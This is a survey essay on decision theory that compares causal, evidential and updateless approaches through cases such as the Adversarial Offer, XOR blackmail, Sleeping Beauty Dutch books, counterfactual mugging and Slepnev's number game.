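Arif Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* describes a causal agent that gives up money to avoid leaving a choice to its later self. One of two boxes, A and B, contains $1,000,000 and the other is empty. The agent may take A now, take B now, or accept $1,000 now and choose between the boxes in five minutes. Five minutes ago, a brain scan predicted which box the agent would end up taking, and the experimenters put the million in the other one. Accepting the $1,000 doesn't affect which box the agent will take or provide any evidence about it, so the money is free.

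Suppose that the scan is 99% accurate and that the agent thinks the million is in A with probability p. CDT assigns these values:

- Take A now: p × $1,000,000
- Take B now: (1 − p) × $1,000,000
- Take $1,000 and choose later: $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

The values of taking A now and taking B now add up to $1,000,000, so at least one of them is $500,000 or more. A CDT agent therefore turns down the $1,000 whenever the scan's accuracy is above 50.1%.

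Ahmed argues that "accept the money and then take B" is not one of the agent's present options. The agent can only hand the decision to its later self, which it expects to pick the empty box 99% of the time. If it could bind itself to taking B later, it would accept the $1,000. This is a reply to the objection that accepting the $1,000 would not change the agent's preference for B, so in five minutes it would still prefer B and be $1,000 richer.

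Unlike the argument from the opt-out, this argument doesn't require the agent to know that it will follow CDT later. Two-boxers often criticize one-boxers for leaving behind $1,000 that has no effect on whether they get the million, but CDT recommends doing the same here.

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed describes a case with no predictor. Suzie believes that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does, and that she is still free. Billy offers her two bets on the proposition P that the condition of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of nature, determined that she would now take Bet 2.

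| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

If Suzie takes Bet 2, P must be true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P must be false and she loses $1. But she cannot affect the distant past, and Bet 1 pays $9 more whether P is true or false. CDT therefore recommends Bet 1, which she is certain to lose. As with a prediction made before the agent's birth, CDT would never recommend that she bind herself to the winning choice, so by that measure this is a blind spot. However, the case depends on Suzie being sure of determinism while treating both bets as open to her, and a causalist might find that combination harder to accept than a seller with a decent record.

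### Tossing a coin

The buyer can beat the seller by tossing a fair coin to choose a box. She can then only guess which box it will take, and it makes an average profit of at least $0.50. However, CDT never gives the buyer a reason to prefer tossing the coin. If one box looks better, CDT recommends that box, and if they look equally good, tossing is no better than a fixed rule such as taking the first box alphabetically. An agent can therefore follow CDT, never toss a coin and keep losing money.

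Ahmed adapts Allan Gibbard and William Harper's story of Death in Damascus to a case in which the coin costs something. Death will collect a traveller tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and he chose the city long ago by predicting where the traveller would be. For a small fee, a merchant offers to toss a coin that Death cannot predict. Lu works through the numbers in *On Dicing with Death*. If survival is worth 10, the toss is worth 5 minus the fee. The causal values of going straight to Damascus and going straight to Aleppo add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. A traveller who follows CDT therefore refuses the coin and is almost certain to die.

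James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, replies that a traveller who is evenly divided about where Death will be already gives himself a 50% chance of survival in either city, so the coin adds nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), think this misdescribes the traveller's situation. In their version, survival is worth $1,000,000, staying in Damascus saves $1,000, and Death is a perfect predictor. The traveller ends up choosing by a process that seems random to him but that Death can predict. He values this choice at $500,500, as if it gave him an even chance of escape, so he sees no reason to pay $1 for a coin that would actually give him one. Even if Joyce is right about the coin, his reply doesn't apply to *Frustration and Delay*, where accepting the $1,000 leaves the agent with the same gambles and more money.

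Lu defends CDT by asking how Death could predict everything about the traveller except the coin, and argues that once we explain this, the case for paying looks much weaker. The worry is reasonable for Death, but the seller in the Adversarial Offer only has to predict a little better than guessing.

Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* describes two trades, one during the traveller's choice and one just after it, that together guarantee him a loss. While choosing a city, he can also buy a bet for 1 unit of utility that pays 3 if he survives. He gives himself an even chance of surviving, so he expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and buys the bet. Once he has chosen, he expects to die, so he accepts 0.5 in return for promising to pay 3 if he survives. The two payments of 3 cancel out, so he loses 0.5 whether or not he survives. He can foresee the second trade, but he will get that offer whether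 or not he buys the bet, so foreseeing it gives him no reason to refuse the first. Demski later replaced this post with a revised argument, after a commenter objected that in other problems the added bets might change which action the agent takes.

A seller can also punish randomisation. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that she watches the buyer and empties both boxes if she sees it toss a coin or detects the brain activity of someone reciting a counting-out rhyme. Tossing the coin would now cause the boxes to be empty, so CDT advises against it, and the buyer goes back to picking the box that looks better. The seller has to respond to the toss itself. If she instead left the boxes empty whenever she predicted a toss, a buyer who suspected that she had done so would expect to find nothing in either box and would walk away.

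The coin also has to be independent of the prediction. Cooper and colleagues consider a seller who simulates the buyer and puts $3 in the box that the simulation does not take. If the original and the simulation toss separate coins, the best policy is to choose a box at random, and CDT recommends this to an agent that thinks it might be the simulation. If their coins must land the same way, the original always picks the empty box, so the best policy is to take neither. The coins will match if the buyer is a program whose random numbers come from a formula that the seller can run.

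### Whether indecision is already random

Neal argues that CDT makes people unpredictable without a coin. He starts from Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the participant to take only that box. After choosing, but before opening anything, the participant must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

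| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet on right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet on wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet on right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet on wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time. A causal agent will then bet that the predictor was right, whichever boxes the agent has taken. But whatever the prediction was, the agent would have made $50 more by making the opposite choice of boxes and the opposite bet. Ahmed uses this against causalists who tell the one-boxer that she could have done better. EDT also recommends one of these worse plans, taking one box and betting that the predictor was right, so the example doesn't favour EDT over CDT.

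If a causal agent tries to choose a whole plan in advance, only the two plans that bet on a wrong prediction remain. Whichever option it leans towards, taking one box or both, it comes to believe that the predictor foresaw this, and the other option looks better. Neal imagines a participant with a button that switches between the two and a timer that will fix the choice at an unknown moment. The participant keeps pressing the button, so the final choice is effectively random. He concludes that forbidding randomisation in such a problem simply forbids CDT. He suggests investigating whether the same argument applies to the Adversarial Offer, but does not do so himself.

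The argument from unpredictability is plausible for people, whose hesitations depend on things like an uncomfortable chair. It is much less plausible for a deterministic program whose source code the seller has, because she can run the code through every change of mind and see what it finally chooses. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a causalist who insists on unpredictability would have to say that no such program can follow CDT. Neal considers a predictor who simulates the participant's thoughts, and argues that CDT then recommends taking one box and betting that the prediction was right. He doubts that any simulation could follow such an unstable process accurately, but an exact copy of a deterministic program could if it ran on the same inputs.

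### Choices that an agent can stand by

Some causalists require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent knows it has made that choice. This rules out buying either box, because a buyer who knows it will take one thinks the money is probably in the other. It also rules out walking away, because a buyer who knows it will walk away thinks both boxes are probably full. Choosing by an unpredictable coin is ratifiable, unless the seller leaves both boxes empty when she foresees the toss, in which case no option is ratifiable.

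In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz defends a version of CDT on which an option must maximise expected utility at the time of choice. He thinks a buyer facing the boxes should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and has no reason to pay the $0.20. If she can foresee it, the buyer has neither a stable choice nor a stable state of indecision. Schwarz says that walking away is then intuitively better than buying, which would remove the problem. He also finds it understandable to say that rationality gives no guidance here, in which case an agent that expects to buy a box may as well pay to avoid the choice.

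He is probably right that his version of CDT never endorses the two steps that lead to a sure loss. But it doesn't recommend that the buyer walk away either. The judgement that walking away is better comes from outside the theory, and a program that has to act on Tuesday needs a rule that produces that judgement.

Ratifiability does not help in a case that Gallow uses to examine CDT in *Escaping the Cycle*. In the version Schwarz discusses, an agent must take one of three boxes arranged in a circle, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next box in the circle. The predictor has put $0 in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the box after it and −$100 in the box before it. An agent that expects to keep its box thinks its box contains $0 and the next one $100. An agent that expects to swap thinks its box contains −$100 and the next one $0. Either way, swapping looks better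 by $100 − $60 = $40, so swapping is ratifiable. If the predictor is always right, the causal agent loses $60, while an evidential agent keeps its box and breaks even.

Gallow compares the agent's earlier and later selves to people who ruin a shared pasture by each acting sensibly. Schwarz rejects the comparison because both selves want the largest total payoff. In his view, the predictor has rigged the game against causal agents by putting −$100 in whichever box they take first. This defence works better here than it would against the Adversarial Offer, since Gallow's agent has to take a box. Even so, the agent should pay up to $60 to leave before the game began, if it could.

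### Playing safe

*Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells, defends two-boxing but rejects causal dominance, the principle on which the usual argument for it rests, and offers a different argument. One of the paper's examples, the Frustrater, closely resembles the Adversarial Offer but adds an envelope containing $40. The agent can take the envelope or one of two boxes. One box contains $100, and a reliable predictor has tried to make it the one that the agent will not take. CDT assigns at least one box an expected value of $50 or more, so an agent that follows CDT passes up the envelope. In a later extension by Spencer, an agent that knows it follows CDT pays $5 beforehand to bind itself to taking the envelope, even though it could have taken the envelope without paying.

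Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, replies that an agent following CDT chooses a box in such cases only if it is neutral about risk. Causalists can therefore adopt a risk-averse version of CDT, on which the agent takes the envelope, or they can say that risk aversion is irrational and so the wish to play safe is a mistake. But risk aversion gives only limited protection against the seller. If she is right 99% of the time, she can put $90 in the boxes instead of $3 and pay out an average of $0.90 for each dollar she takes. The buyer then sees at least an even chance of gaining $89 against the loss of $1, and an agent cautious enough to refuse that would refuse many good bets in ordinary life.

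Oesterheld and Conitzer find it more promising to give the buyer a range of probabilities. The buyer might consider several probability distributions, including one on which Box 1 is probably empty and one on which Box 2 is, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. It would then decline the Adversarial Offer and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This protects the buyer only if the range is wide enough. If the buyer thinks each box is between 25% and 75% likely to be full, a purchase is worth at worst 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so it declines. If its range is 40% to 60%, a purchase is worth at least 0.4 × $3 − $1 = $0.20, so it buys a box.

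## Why an evidential agent pays the XOR blackmailer

An evidential agent would decline the Adversarial Offer, because buying a box is evidence that the box is empty. In other problems, treating a choice as evidence makes the agent worse off. The traditional example is the smoking lesion, which Brian Skyrms described in 1980.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. The paper *Functional Decision Theory* values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, an evidential agent calculates the same expected values as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking.

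EDT recommends not smoking, although abstaining cannot remove a lesion. CDT recommends smoking, which is worth an extra $1,000 whether or not the agent has the lesion. Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news", because the agent gives up something it enjoys to get good news about a fact it cannot change.

Ellery Eells's reply, the tickle defence, is that the lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to. An agent that notices this urge, or tickle, already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. Suppose 90% of people with the urge have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. The agent's chance of avoiding the cancer is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 10.8% either way. Under EDT, refraining is worth $108,000 and smoking $109,000, so EDT recommends smoking.

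The essay *Can you control the past?* uses a more everyday example from Ahmed. Someone wakes up with no working clock and wonders whether to run to work. People who run to work are often already late, but many of them run because they know they're late. This person doesn't know the time, so running would not be further evidence of being late, and EDT gives no reason against it.

The defence requires an agent that can observe whatever influences its decision. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, notes that the defence can fail if the agent lacks a good model of itself or thinks it belongs to a group of agents that decide similarly. The defence can also undermine EDT's case for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If an agent's inclinations already reveal what the predictor foresaw, taking both boxes gives no further evidence that the opaque box is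 empty, so EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject EDT but still advise philosophers to abandon the smoking lesion problem. The problem oddly requires the agent to choose without knowing its own desires. Also, nobody would smoke in a population of evidential agents, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. An agent that refrains must therefore have false beliefs about people like itself, which are not a flaw in its decision theory.

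### The blackmail letter

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case that the tickle defence does not reach. It involves the same wealthy trading agent as counterfactual blackmail, and the same honest researcher who can predict it perfectly from its code, but no virus. There is a rumour about the head of a company the agent has invested in, and the agent gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether the rumour is true, writes a letter asking for $100 million, and sends it only if exactly one of these statements is true:

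- There is a scandal.
- The agent will pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains the whole procedure, which is now known as XOR blackmail, after the "exclusive or" of logic. In *termite dilemma*, a short reference entry on a version that replaces the scandal with a termite infestation, Yudkowsky objects that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail, because the letter's author did not cause the infestation and does not threaten to cause one.

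What happens depends on the agent's policy and on whether there is a scandal:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent would pay | Letter comes; loses $100 million | No letter; loses $150 million |
| The agent would refuse | No letter; loses nothing | Letter comes; loses $150 million |

The expected losses are:

- Paying policy: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
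- Refusing policy: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

The scandal is equally likely under both policies, so a policy of paying does not reduce the risk. But once the letter has arrived, only two cells of the table are still possible. If the agent pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so EDT recommends paying. The researcher can see this in the code, and collects $100 million whenever the rumour is false.

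An evidential agent still pays if it notices its urge to pay, because the link between payment and the scandal comes from the letter, not the urge. However well the agent knows itself, a refusal would still mean that there is a scandal. Requiring a ratifiable choice does not help either, because paying still looks best to an agent that knows it will pay. Casper turns the smoking lesion into the same kind of case by having an honest and all-knowing predictor tell the agent that either it has the lesion and will smoke, or it has no lesion and will not.

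The researcher does have to be a very good predictor. *Functional Decision Theory* treats replacing the perfect predictor with a fallible one as a trivial exercise, but the result depends heavily on the stakes. Let r be the probability that the researcher predicts correctly, with or without a scandal. An agent that refuses receives the letter with probability 0.004r when there is a scandal and 0.996(1 − r) when there is none. Refusing looks worse than losing $100 million only if the scandal is then more than twice as likely as its absence:

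0.004r > 2 × 0.996(1 − r), which gives r > 0.998

If the researcher is right 99% of the time, an agent that refuses has only a 28% chance of a scandal and an expected loss of about $43 million, so EDT recommends refusing. A researcher who demands this much therefore needs almost perfect foresight, but a smaller demand requires less accuracy. In the termite version in *Functional Decision Theory*, the demand is $1,000 and the infestation would cost $1,000,000. If infestations are as rare as the scandal, an evidential agent pays a predictor who is right only about 53% of the time.

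### Before and after the letter

Before it reads any letter, an evidential agent would bind itself to refuse. Committing to refuse is not evidence of a scandal, so the probability of one stays at 0.4%, and the expected loss falls from $100.2 million to $0.6 million. The agent would pay up to $99.6 million to make the commitment. This holds even if the researcher has already made the prediction and posted the letter, as long as the agent has not learned whether one was sent.

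Once the agent has the letter, the same patch looks terrible to it. If it accepted the patch, it would refuse to pay, which would mean there is a scandal. The agent expects to lose $150 million with the patch and $100 million without it, so it would pay almost $50 million to stop anyone from installing it.

The agent foresees this failure. Its preferences have not changed, and it learns nothing from the letter about the procedure that it could not have known beforehand. But it now compares its options only across the cases in which the letter came. This excludes the case that made refusing attractive, where there is no letter and no scandal.

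*Can you control the past?* describes a predictor who repeats the trick every day. An agent that pays receives many letters, but if it stopped paying, letters would come only as often as termites do. The essay identifies no point at which EDT would tell the agent to stop. An agent that can rewrite itself can partly avoid this by paying in response to the current letter and committing to refuse all later ones, since it has not yet seen those.

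Another escape is to make the agent certain that it will not pay, because EDT cannot condition on an action with zero probability. *Functional Decision Theory* objects that the agent's designers would then have to work out the right action themselves and train the agent to expect to take it.

It is also dangerous for an evidential agent to rely on its expectations about itself. In one example, the agent can take $1 or $100. It is almost certain that it will take the $1, and believes that it would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had disrupted its decision, in which case it would need a $1,000 check-up. Taking the $100 is therefore evidence of a net loss of $900, so it takes the $1 and confirms its expectation. A CDT agent ignores the correlation and takes the $100. Casper suggests that someone could exploit an evidential agent by using its training data to make it believe that a bad decision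 is correlated with a good outcome.

### A Dutch book against Sleeping Beauty

XOR blackmail requires a predictor, but an evidential agent can lose money without one. One example builds on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. Halfers say that when she wakes, she should be 1/2 confident that the coin landed heads, because she knew all along that she would wake. Thirders say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

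Christopher Hitchcock designed a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. Each time she wakes, she takes one that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. She loses 5 in total whether the coin lands heads (−15 + 10) or tails (15 − 10 − 10). A causal halfer finds each bet fair and can accept them all. An evidential halfer reasons that if the coin landed tails, she will make the same choice on both days, so on waking she values the bet at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 and declines. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position in this way and argues that CDT is not a suitable theory for the problem.

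That escape depends on Beauty having the same information whenever she wakes. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, changes the set-up so that she does not. She now wakes on both days, again with no memory of Monday on Tuesday. One coin decides whether her Monday room is white or black. Another decides whether her Tuesday room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. The bookmaker offers her one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes in a white or black room:

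| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, on Sunday | +22 | −20 |
| Bet 2, in each white or black room | −24, once | +9, twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

On Sunday both causal and evidential agents accept bet 1, since its expected value is 0.5 × 22 − 0.5 × 20 = 1. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Three sequences of rooms are equally likely: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. So there is a 2/3 chance that her other room is black. Halfers and thirders should agree on this, because she sees white only once in each sequence.

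The two theories value bet 2 as follows:

- CDT: 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2
- EDT: 2/3 × (9 + 9) − 1/3 × 24 = 4

The causal agent counts only the bet in front of her and declines. The evidential agent takes her choice as evidence of what she does in the black room, where she would face the same decision with the colours swapped. She therefore counts the wins from both rooms and accepts in either one. Combined with bet 1, this means she loses 2 whatever happens.

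Accepting the bet in a black room loses only when the sequence is black then grey. Seeing white rules out that sequence, so she counts the black room only in cases where the bet wins. In a black room, she makes the same mistake about white rooms. The blackmailed agent makes a similar mistake, because it also treats its choice as evidence about other facts after its observation has ruled out the unfavourable cases.

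Conitzer does not ask whether Beauty would bind herself in advance, but the answer follows from his figures. On Sunday, a policy of always accepting bet 2 has an expected value of 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3. She should pay anything less than 3 to bind herself to refuse it, while keeping bet 1, which has an expected gain of 1. After she wakes in a white or black room, she values the policy at 4 and rejects the same commitment, which makes this another foreseen failure.

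She could escape by insisting that her choice in a white room is no evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer compares this to seeing Kim treat someone on her left kindly and refusing to conclude anything about how she treats people on her right. The argument also works without a perfect correlation. Accepting in one room only has to raise the probability that she accepts in the other by more than 1/3, because EDT values the bet at 6 times that increase, minus 2.

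The bookmaker has no unfair advantage, because he could sleep and wake alongside Beauty with the same memory loss. Conitzer also removes the memory loss by replacing her with two women who think alike, share a bank account and wake in separate rooms. Each makes the same calculation, and together they lose 2. He admits that a Dutch book against two people less clearly shows irrationality, but these two want exactly the same thing, unlike the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

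### Paying for bad news

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis was right about EDT but chose a poor example in Newcomb's problem, because functional decision theory also recommends taking one box, and does so without managing the news. They offer a new case in which John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a red or green light. Red is 90% likely if the coin landed tails and 10% likely if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that the light in any later round is also red. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he would make the same choice each time he saw red.

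If John refuses to pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, he may be seeing a light that he rigged in an earlier round, so a red light is weaker evidence of torture. In a version where the two lights also differ in brightness, which avoids most disputes about how to reason in such situations, the chance of torture given a red light falls to about 86.7%. EDT therefore recommends paying, even though the money only makes red lights more common and doesn't change his overall chance of torture.

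Under EDT, he should commit before the first round to keeping his money, because the chance of torture is 50% under either policy. Requiring ratifiability would probably also change EDT's verdict, but Isaacs and Levinstein reject that requirement because it sometimes forbids every option.

They are less troubled by a version of Newcomb's problem in which experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An evidential agent that knows the contents takes both boxes, as it does when the boxes are transparent, and probably finds no million. So it pays to stay ignorant, takes one box and most likely gets the million. The payment at least prevents a choice that the agent already regards as bad, much like the $0.20 that the causal agent pays to avoid the Adversarial Offer. John's dollar, by contrast, changes none of his later options.

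### What evidentialists reply

Ahmed, whose 2021 book Isaacs and Levinstein discuss, replies that "ostrich-like" can mean several things. In some senses every standard decision theory is ostrich-like, and in others not even EDT is. He would reserve the term for a theory that tells people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT does not recommend the pill, because taking it is not evidence that things are going well. *Can you control the past?* adds that managing the news is hard for a rational agent. Someone who is 70% confident that her candidate lost yesterday's election will still be 70% confident if she refuses to read the newspaper. Isaacs and Levinstein accept Ahmed's point about the word but maintain that EDT gives John bad advice.

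A more substantial defence of paying the blackmailer is that the agent has no better option left. It would like to refuse and have no scandal, but once the letter has arrived, the agent is certain that the letter is true, which rules out that combination. Telling it to refuse because payment cannot affect the scandal means asking it to plan for a mistake by a researcher who never makes one. Average returns also seem to favour paying. Ahmed and Huw Price defended one-boxing in 2012 because people who take one box foreseeably do better on average. Among agents who hold the letter, those who pay lose $100 million and those who refuse lose $150 million.

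But the comparison leaves out most of the agents who refuse. Out of 1,000 agents with a refusing policy, about 4 have a scandal and receive the letter, and the other 996 lose nothing. Out of 1,000 with a paying policy, about 996 receive the letter and pay, and the other 4 have a scandal anyway. Refusers who hold the letter look unlucky because the letter reaches only refusers who have a scandal. An evidentialist can insist, like the one-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, that it is fair to compare only agents with the same evidence. This makes the decision to pay consistent, but the EDT agent used the wider comparison the day before, when it would have given up $99.6 million to become disposed to refuse.

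Isaacs and Levinstein turn Ahmed and Price's reasoning against EDT in John's case as well. People who pay for red lights are tortured as often as people who don't, and they end up slightly poorer.

Others would amend EDT. *Egan and Agents* proposes a test for cases in which EDT would mislead an agent about something its action does not cause. In those cases the agent should replace its conditional probabilities with fictional ones that are equal for every action. A blackmailed agent that did this would treat the scandal as equally likely whether or not it paid, so it would refuse. The same substitution would make an agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so evidentialists who want the million have reason to prefer a different amendment. Conitzer considers a more limited change, in which an agent treats its choice as evidence about lesions and predictors but not about decisions by similar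 agents. He doubts that anyone can make this distinction coherently, and an agent that made it would still pay the blackmailer.

### How EDT handles retro-blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein write that EDT is unstable under self-modification for reasons similar to CDT's, but they do not work through an example. EDT does better than CDT in retro-blackmail, where the researcher has the agent's original code. Before any demand arrives, the agent considers a patch that would make it refuse to pay. Accepting the patch is evidence that the program the researcher is studying also accepts it, so the agent expects to lose nothing if it accepts and $100 million if it declines. It accepts, and the researcher does not use the virus.

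If the agent first hears of the scheme when the virus is already out, EDT pays, just as CDT does. The two theories compare as follows:

| When someone offers the patch | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Retro-blackmail, before any demand | Declines, and later pays | Accepts, and no demand comes |
| Retro-blackmail, after the demand | Declines and pays | Declines and pays |
| XOR blackmail, before the letter | Would refuse to pay anyway | Accepts |
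| XOR blackmail, after the letter | Would refuse to pay anyway | Declines and pays |

An evidential agent has reason to accept a patch against the blackmailer until it reads the letter, whereas a causal agent loses its reason once someone obtains its code. This usually gives the evidential agent more time. But if the letter is the first thing it ever reads, there is no earlier moment at which it would approve the patch, and the foreseen failure becomes a blind spot.

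EDT keeps its advantage in retro-blackmail only while the agent's choice gives it new evidence about the studied program. If an agent relied on the tickle defence and knew its own inclinations well enough to infer what the program would do, accepting the patch would tell it nothing more about the program. It would then have the same reason to decline as a causal agent.

*Can you control the past?* describes a harsher letter that favours EDT. Once a year, a predictor puts termites in the house of anyone she expects to refuse to pay $1,000, then writes to everyone to explain. An EDT agent pays and keeps the house sound. A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't change whether the termites are there, and has an infestation every year. The essay still regards the original XOR letter as a solidly damning case against EDT. It suggests that an attractive version of EDT would have the agent follow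 the policy it would have wanted to commit to from a standpoint that excludes some of its current knowledge. Any standpoint from before the letter arrived works for the XOR case, but the essay says it is extremely unclear which one an agent should use in general.

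## How an updateless agent loses a bargaining game to a weaker player

An agent that follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to needs to know when it would have made the commitment. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, puts that moment as early as possible. The agent ranks complete policies by its starting beliefs, ignoring any observations it has made since. It then takes the action that the best policy prescribes for its actual situation.

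### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging shows the difference this makes. An honest predictor who knows the agent well tosses a fair coin. On heads, she pays the agent $10 if she predicts that it would have given her $1 on tails. The coin has landed tails, so she explains the arrangement and asks for the $1.

Paying now can't bring about the $10, so CDT recommends refusing. EDT agrees, because the agent has seen the coin and paying would not be evidence of a win. Judged before the toss, with a predictor who is always right, the two policies are worth:

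- Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50
- Refuse on tails: $0

UDT therefore recommends paying. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If she is right with probability r, the paying policy is worth 5r − 0.5 and the refusing policy is worth 5(1 − r), so paying is better whenever r is above 0.55.

A causal or evidential agent that heard about the game before the toss would give up almost $4.50 to bind itself to paying, but an updateless agent doesn't need to bind itself. Soares and Fallenstein argue more generally that an agent that chooses policies can always pick the policy of responding to each observation as an ordinary agent would, whereas an ordinary agent cannot always act on the best policy. Choosing by policy is therefore never worse when judged by the agent's starting beliefs, though those beliefs may be mistaken.

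### Choosing the output of a procedure

Choosing by policy does not by itself protect an agent from retro-blackmail, where the blackmailer studies the agent's original code. UDT therefore also assumes that identical procedures give identical outputs. When the agent considers an option, it supposes that its procedure outputs that option everywhere the procedure runs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy, it compares the outcome where both cooperate with the outcome where both defect, and cooperates.

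Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) rests on the same idea. *Functional Decision Theory* illustrates it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, they must both show 7336. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink. An FDT agent treats a good prediction of its choice like the matching sums and the smoking lesion like the matching colours. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem, a combination that neither CDT nor EDT recommends.

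FDT also does better than causal and evidential decision theory in Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers it a lift if it will pay her $1,000 in town. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. A causal or evidential agent would have no reason to pay once in town, so it can't honestly promise to, and she usually leaves it to die, a loss equivalent to $1,000,000. An FDT agent would pay, so it nearly always gets the lift.

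The paper mostly describes an FDT agent as choosing one output for its current situation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, as UDT does, but they think the difference matters only when several agents interact.

### The number game

Soares and Fallenstein describe a bargaining game, devised by Vladimir Slepnev, in which UDT gives an uncomfortable result. A human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely.

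The human knows little about UDT except that the agent is a very powerful predictor. She reasons that it will foresee her number and write the largest one that keeps the total within 10. If she writes 5, it will write 5, and if she writes 9, it will write 1. Writing 10 would be risky, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to keep the total within 10. So she writes 9, and the agent writes 1 and gets the smaller share even though it is the better predictor.

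The agent's skill at predicting the human hurts it because she knows about that skill. If she thought the agent was guessing, writing 9 would be a gamble. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2015 forum thread, uses a smaller game to show how little skill this takes. Each player names 1 or 2, and the total may not exceed 3. Naming 1 guarantees the human $1. Naming 2 gets her $2 if the agent foresees it and names 1, but nothing if the agent wrongly expects her to name 1 and so names 2. If the agent is right with probability p, naming 2 gets her $2p on average, so she should name 2 whenever p is above one half.

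Contributors to the thread compare the game to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who can foresee everything loses to one who has resolved not to swerve. One contributor points out that a rock on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver. Another objects that nobody has really lost the number game, since the agent leaves with more than it had before.

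The problem isn't unique to UDT, since a causal agent that could simulate the human would also write 1. Choosing by policy protects an updateless agent from blackmail, but not from this loss. The agent sets aside its observations when it ranks policies, but in the ordinary version of the theory it still uses what it has calculated, and it learns the human's number by calculation. Once it has simulated her, it takes her writing 9 as fixed under every policy it compares, much as a causal agent takes the contents of Newcomb's boxes as fixed.

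### Whether the agent could refuse to give way

A contributor to the thread asks why the agent doesn't rewrite itself to always write 9. This would help only if the human learned of the change and wrote 1 in response. Let q be the probability that she would, according to the agent's starting beliefs. The new policy is then worth $9q. Giving way is worth $1 whether or not she would have adapted, so the rewrite helps only if q exceeds 1/9. In Slepnev's story, the human relies on the agent's reputation and cannot inspect its code, so q is close to zero and the agent should reject the rewrite.

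Some writers on updatelessness suggest that the agent give way only some of the time. If it foresees a 9, it could write 1 with a probability just below 5/9 and otherwise write something larger. The human would then expect slightly less than $5 from writing 9, so she would do better to write 5 and let the agent do the same. Against a human who doesn't know about this policy, however, the agent would average about 56 cents instead of the $1 it would get by always giving way. The policy also relies on both players regarding an even split as fair.

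### Racing to commit first

Two updateless agents could each try to take the human's role. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how this could happen among agents that care only about the consequences of their actions and not about how their options arose. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when they expect the other side to give in, and they give in to threats they find credible. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to.

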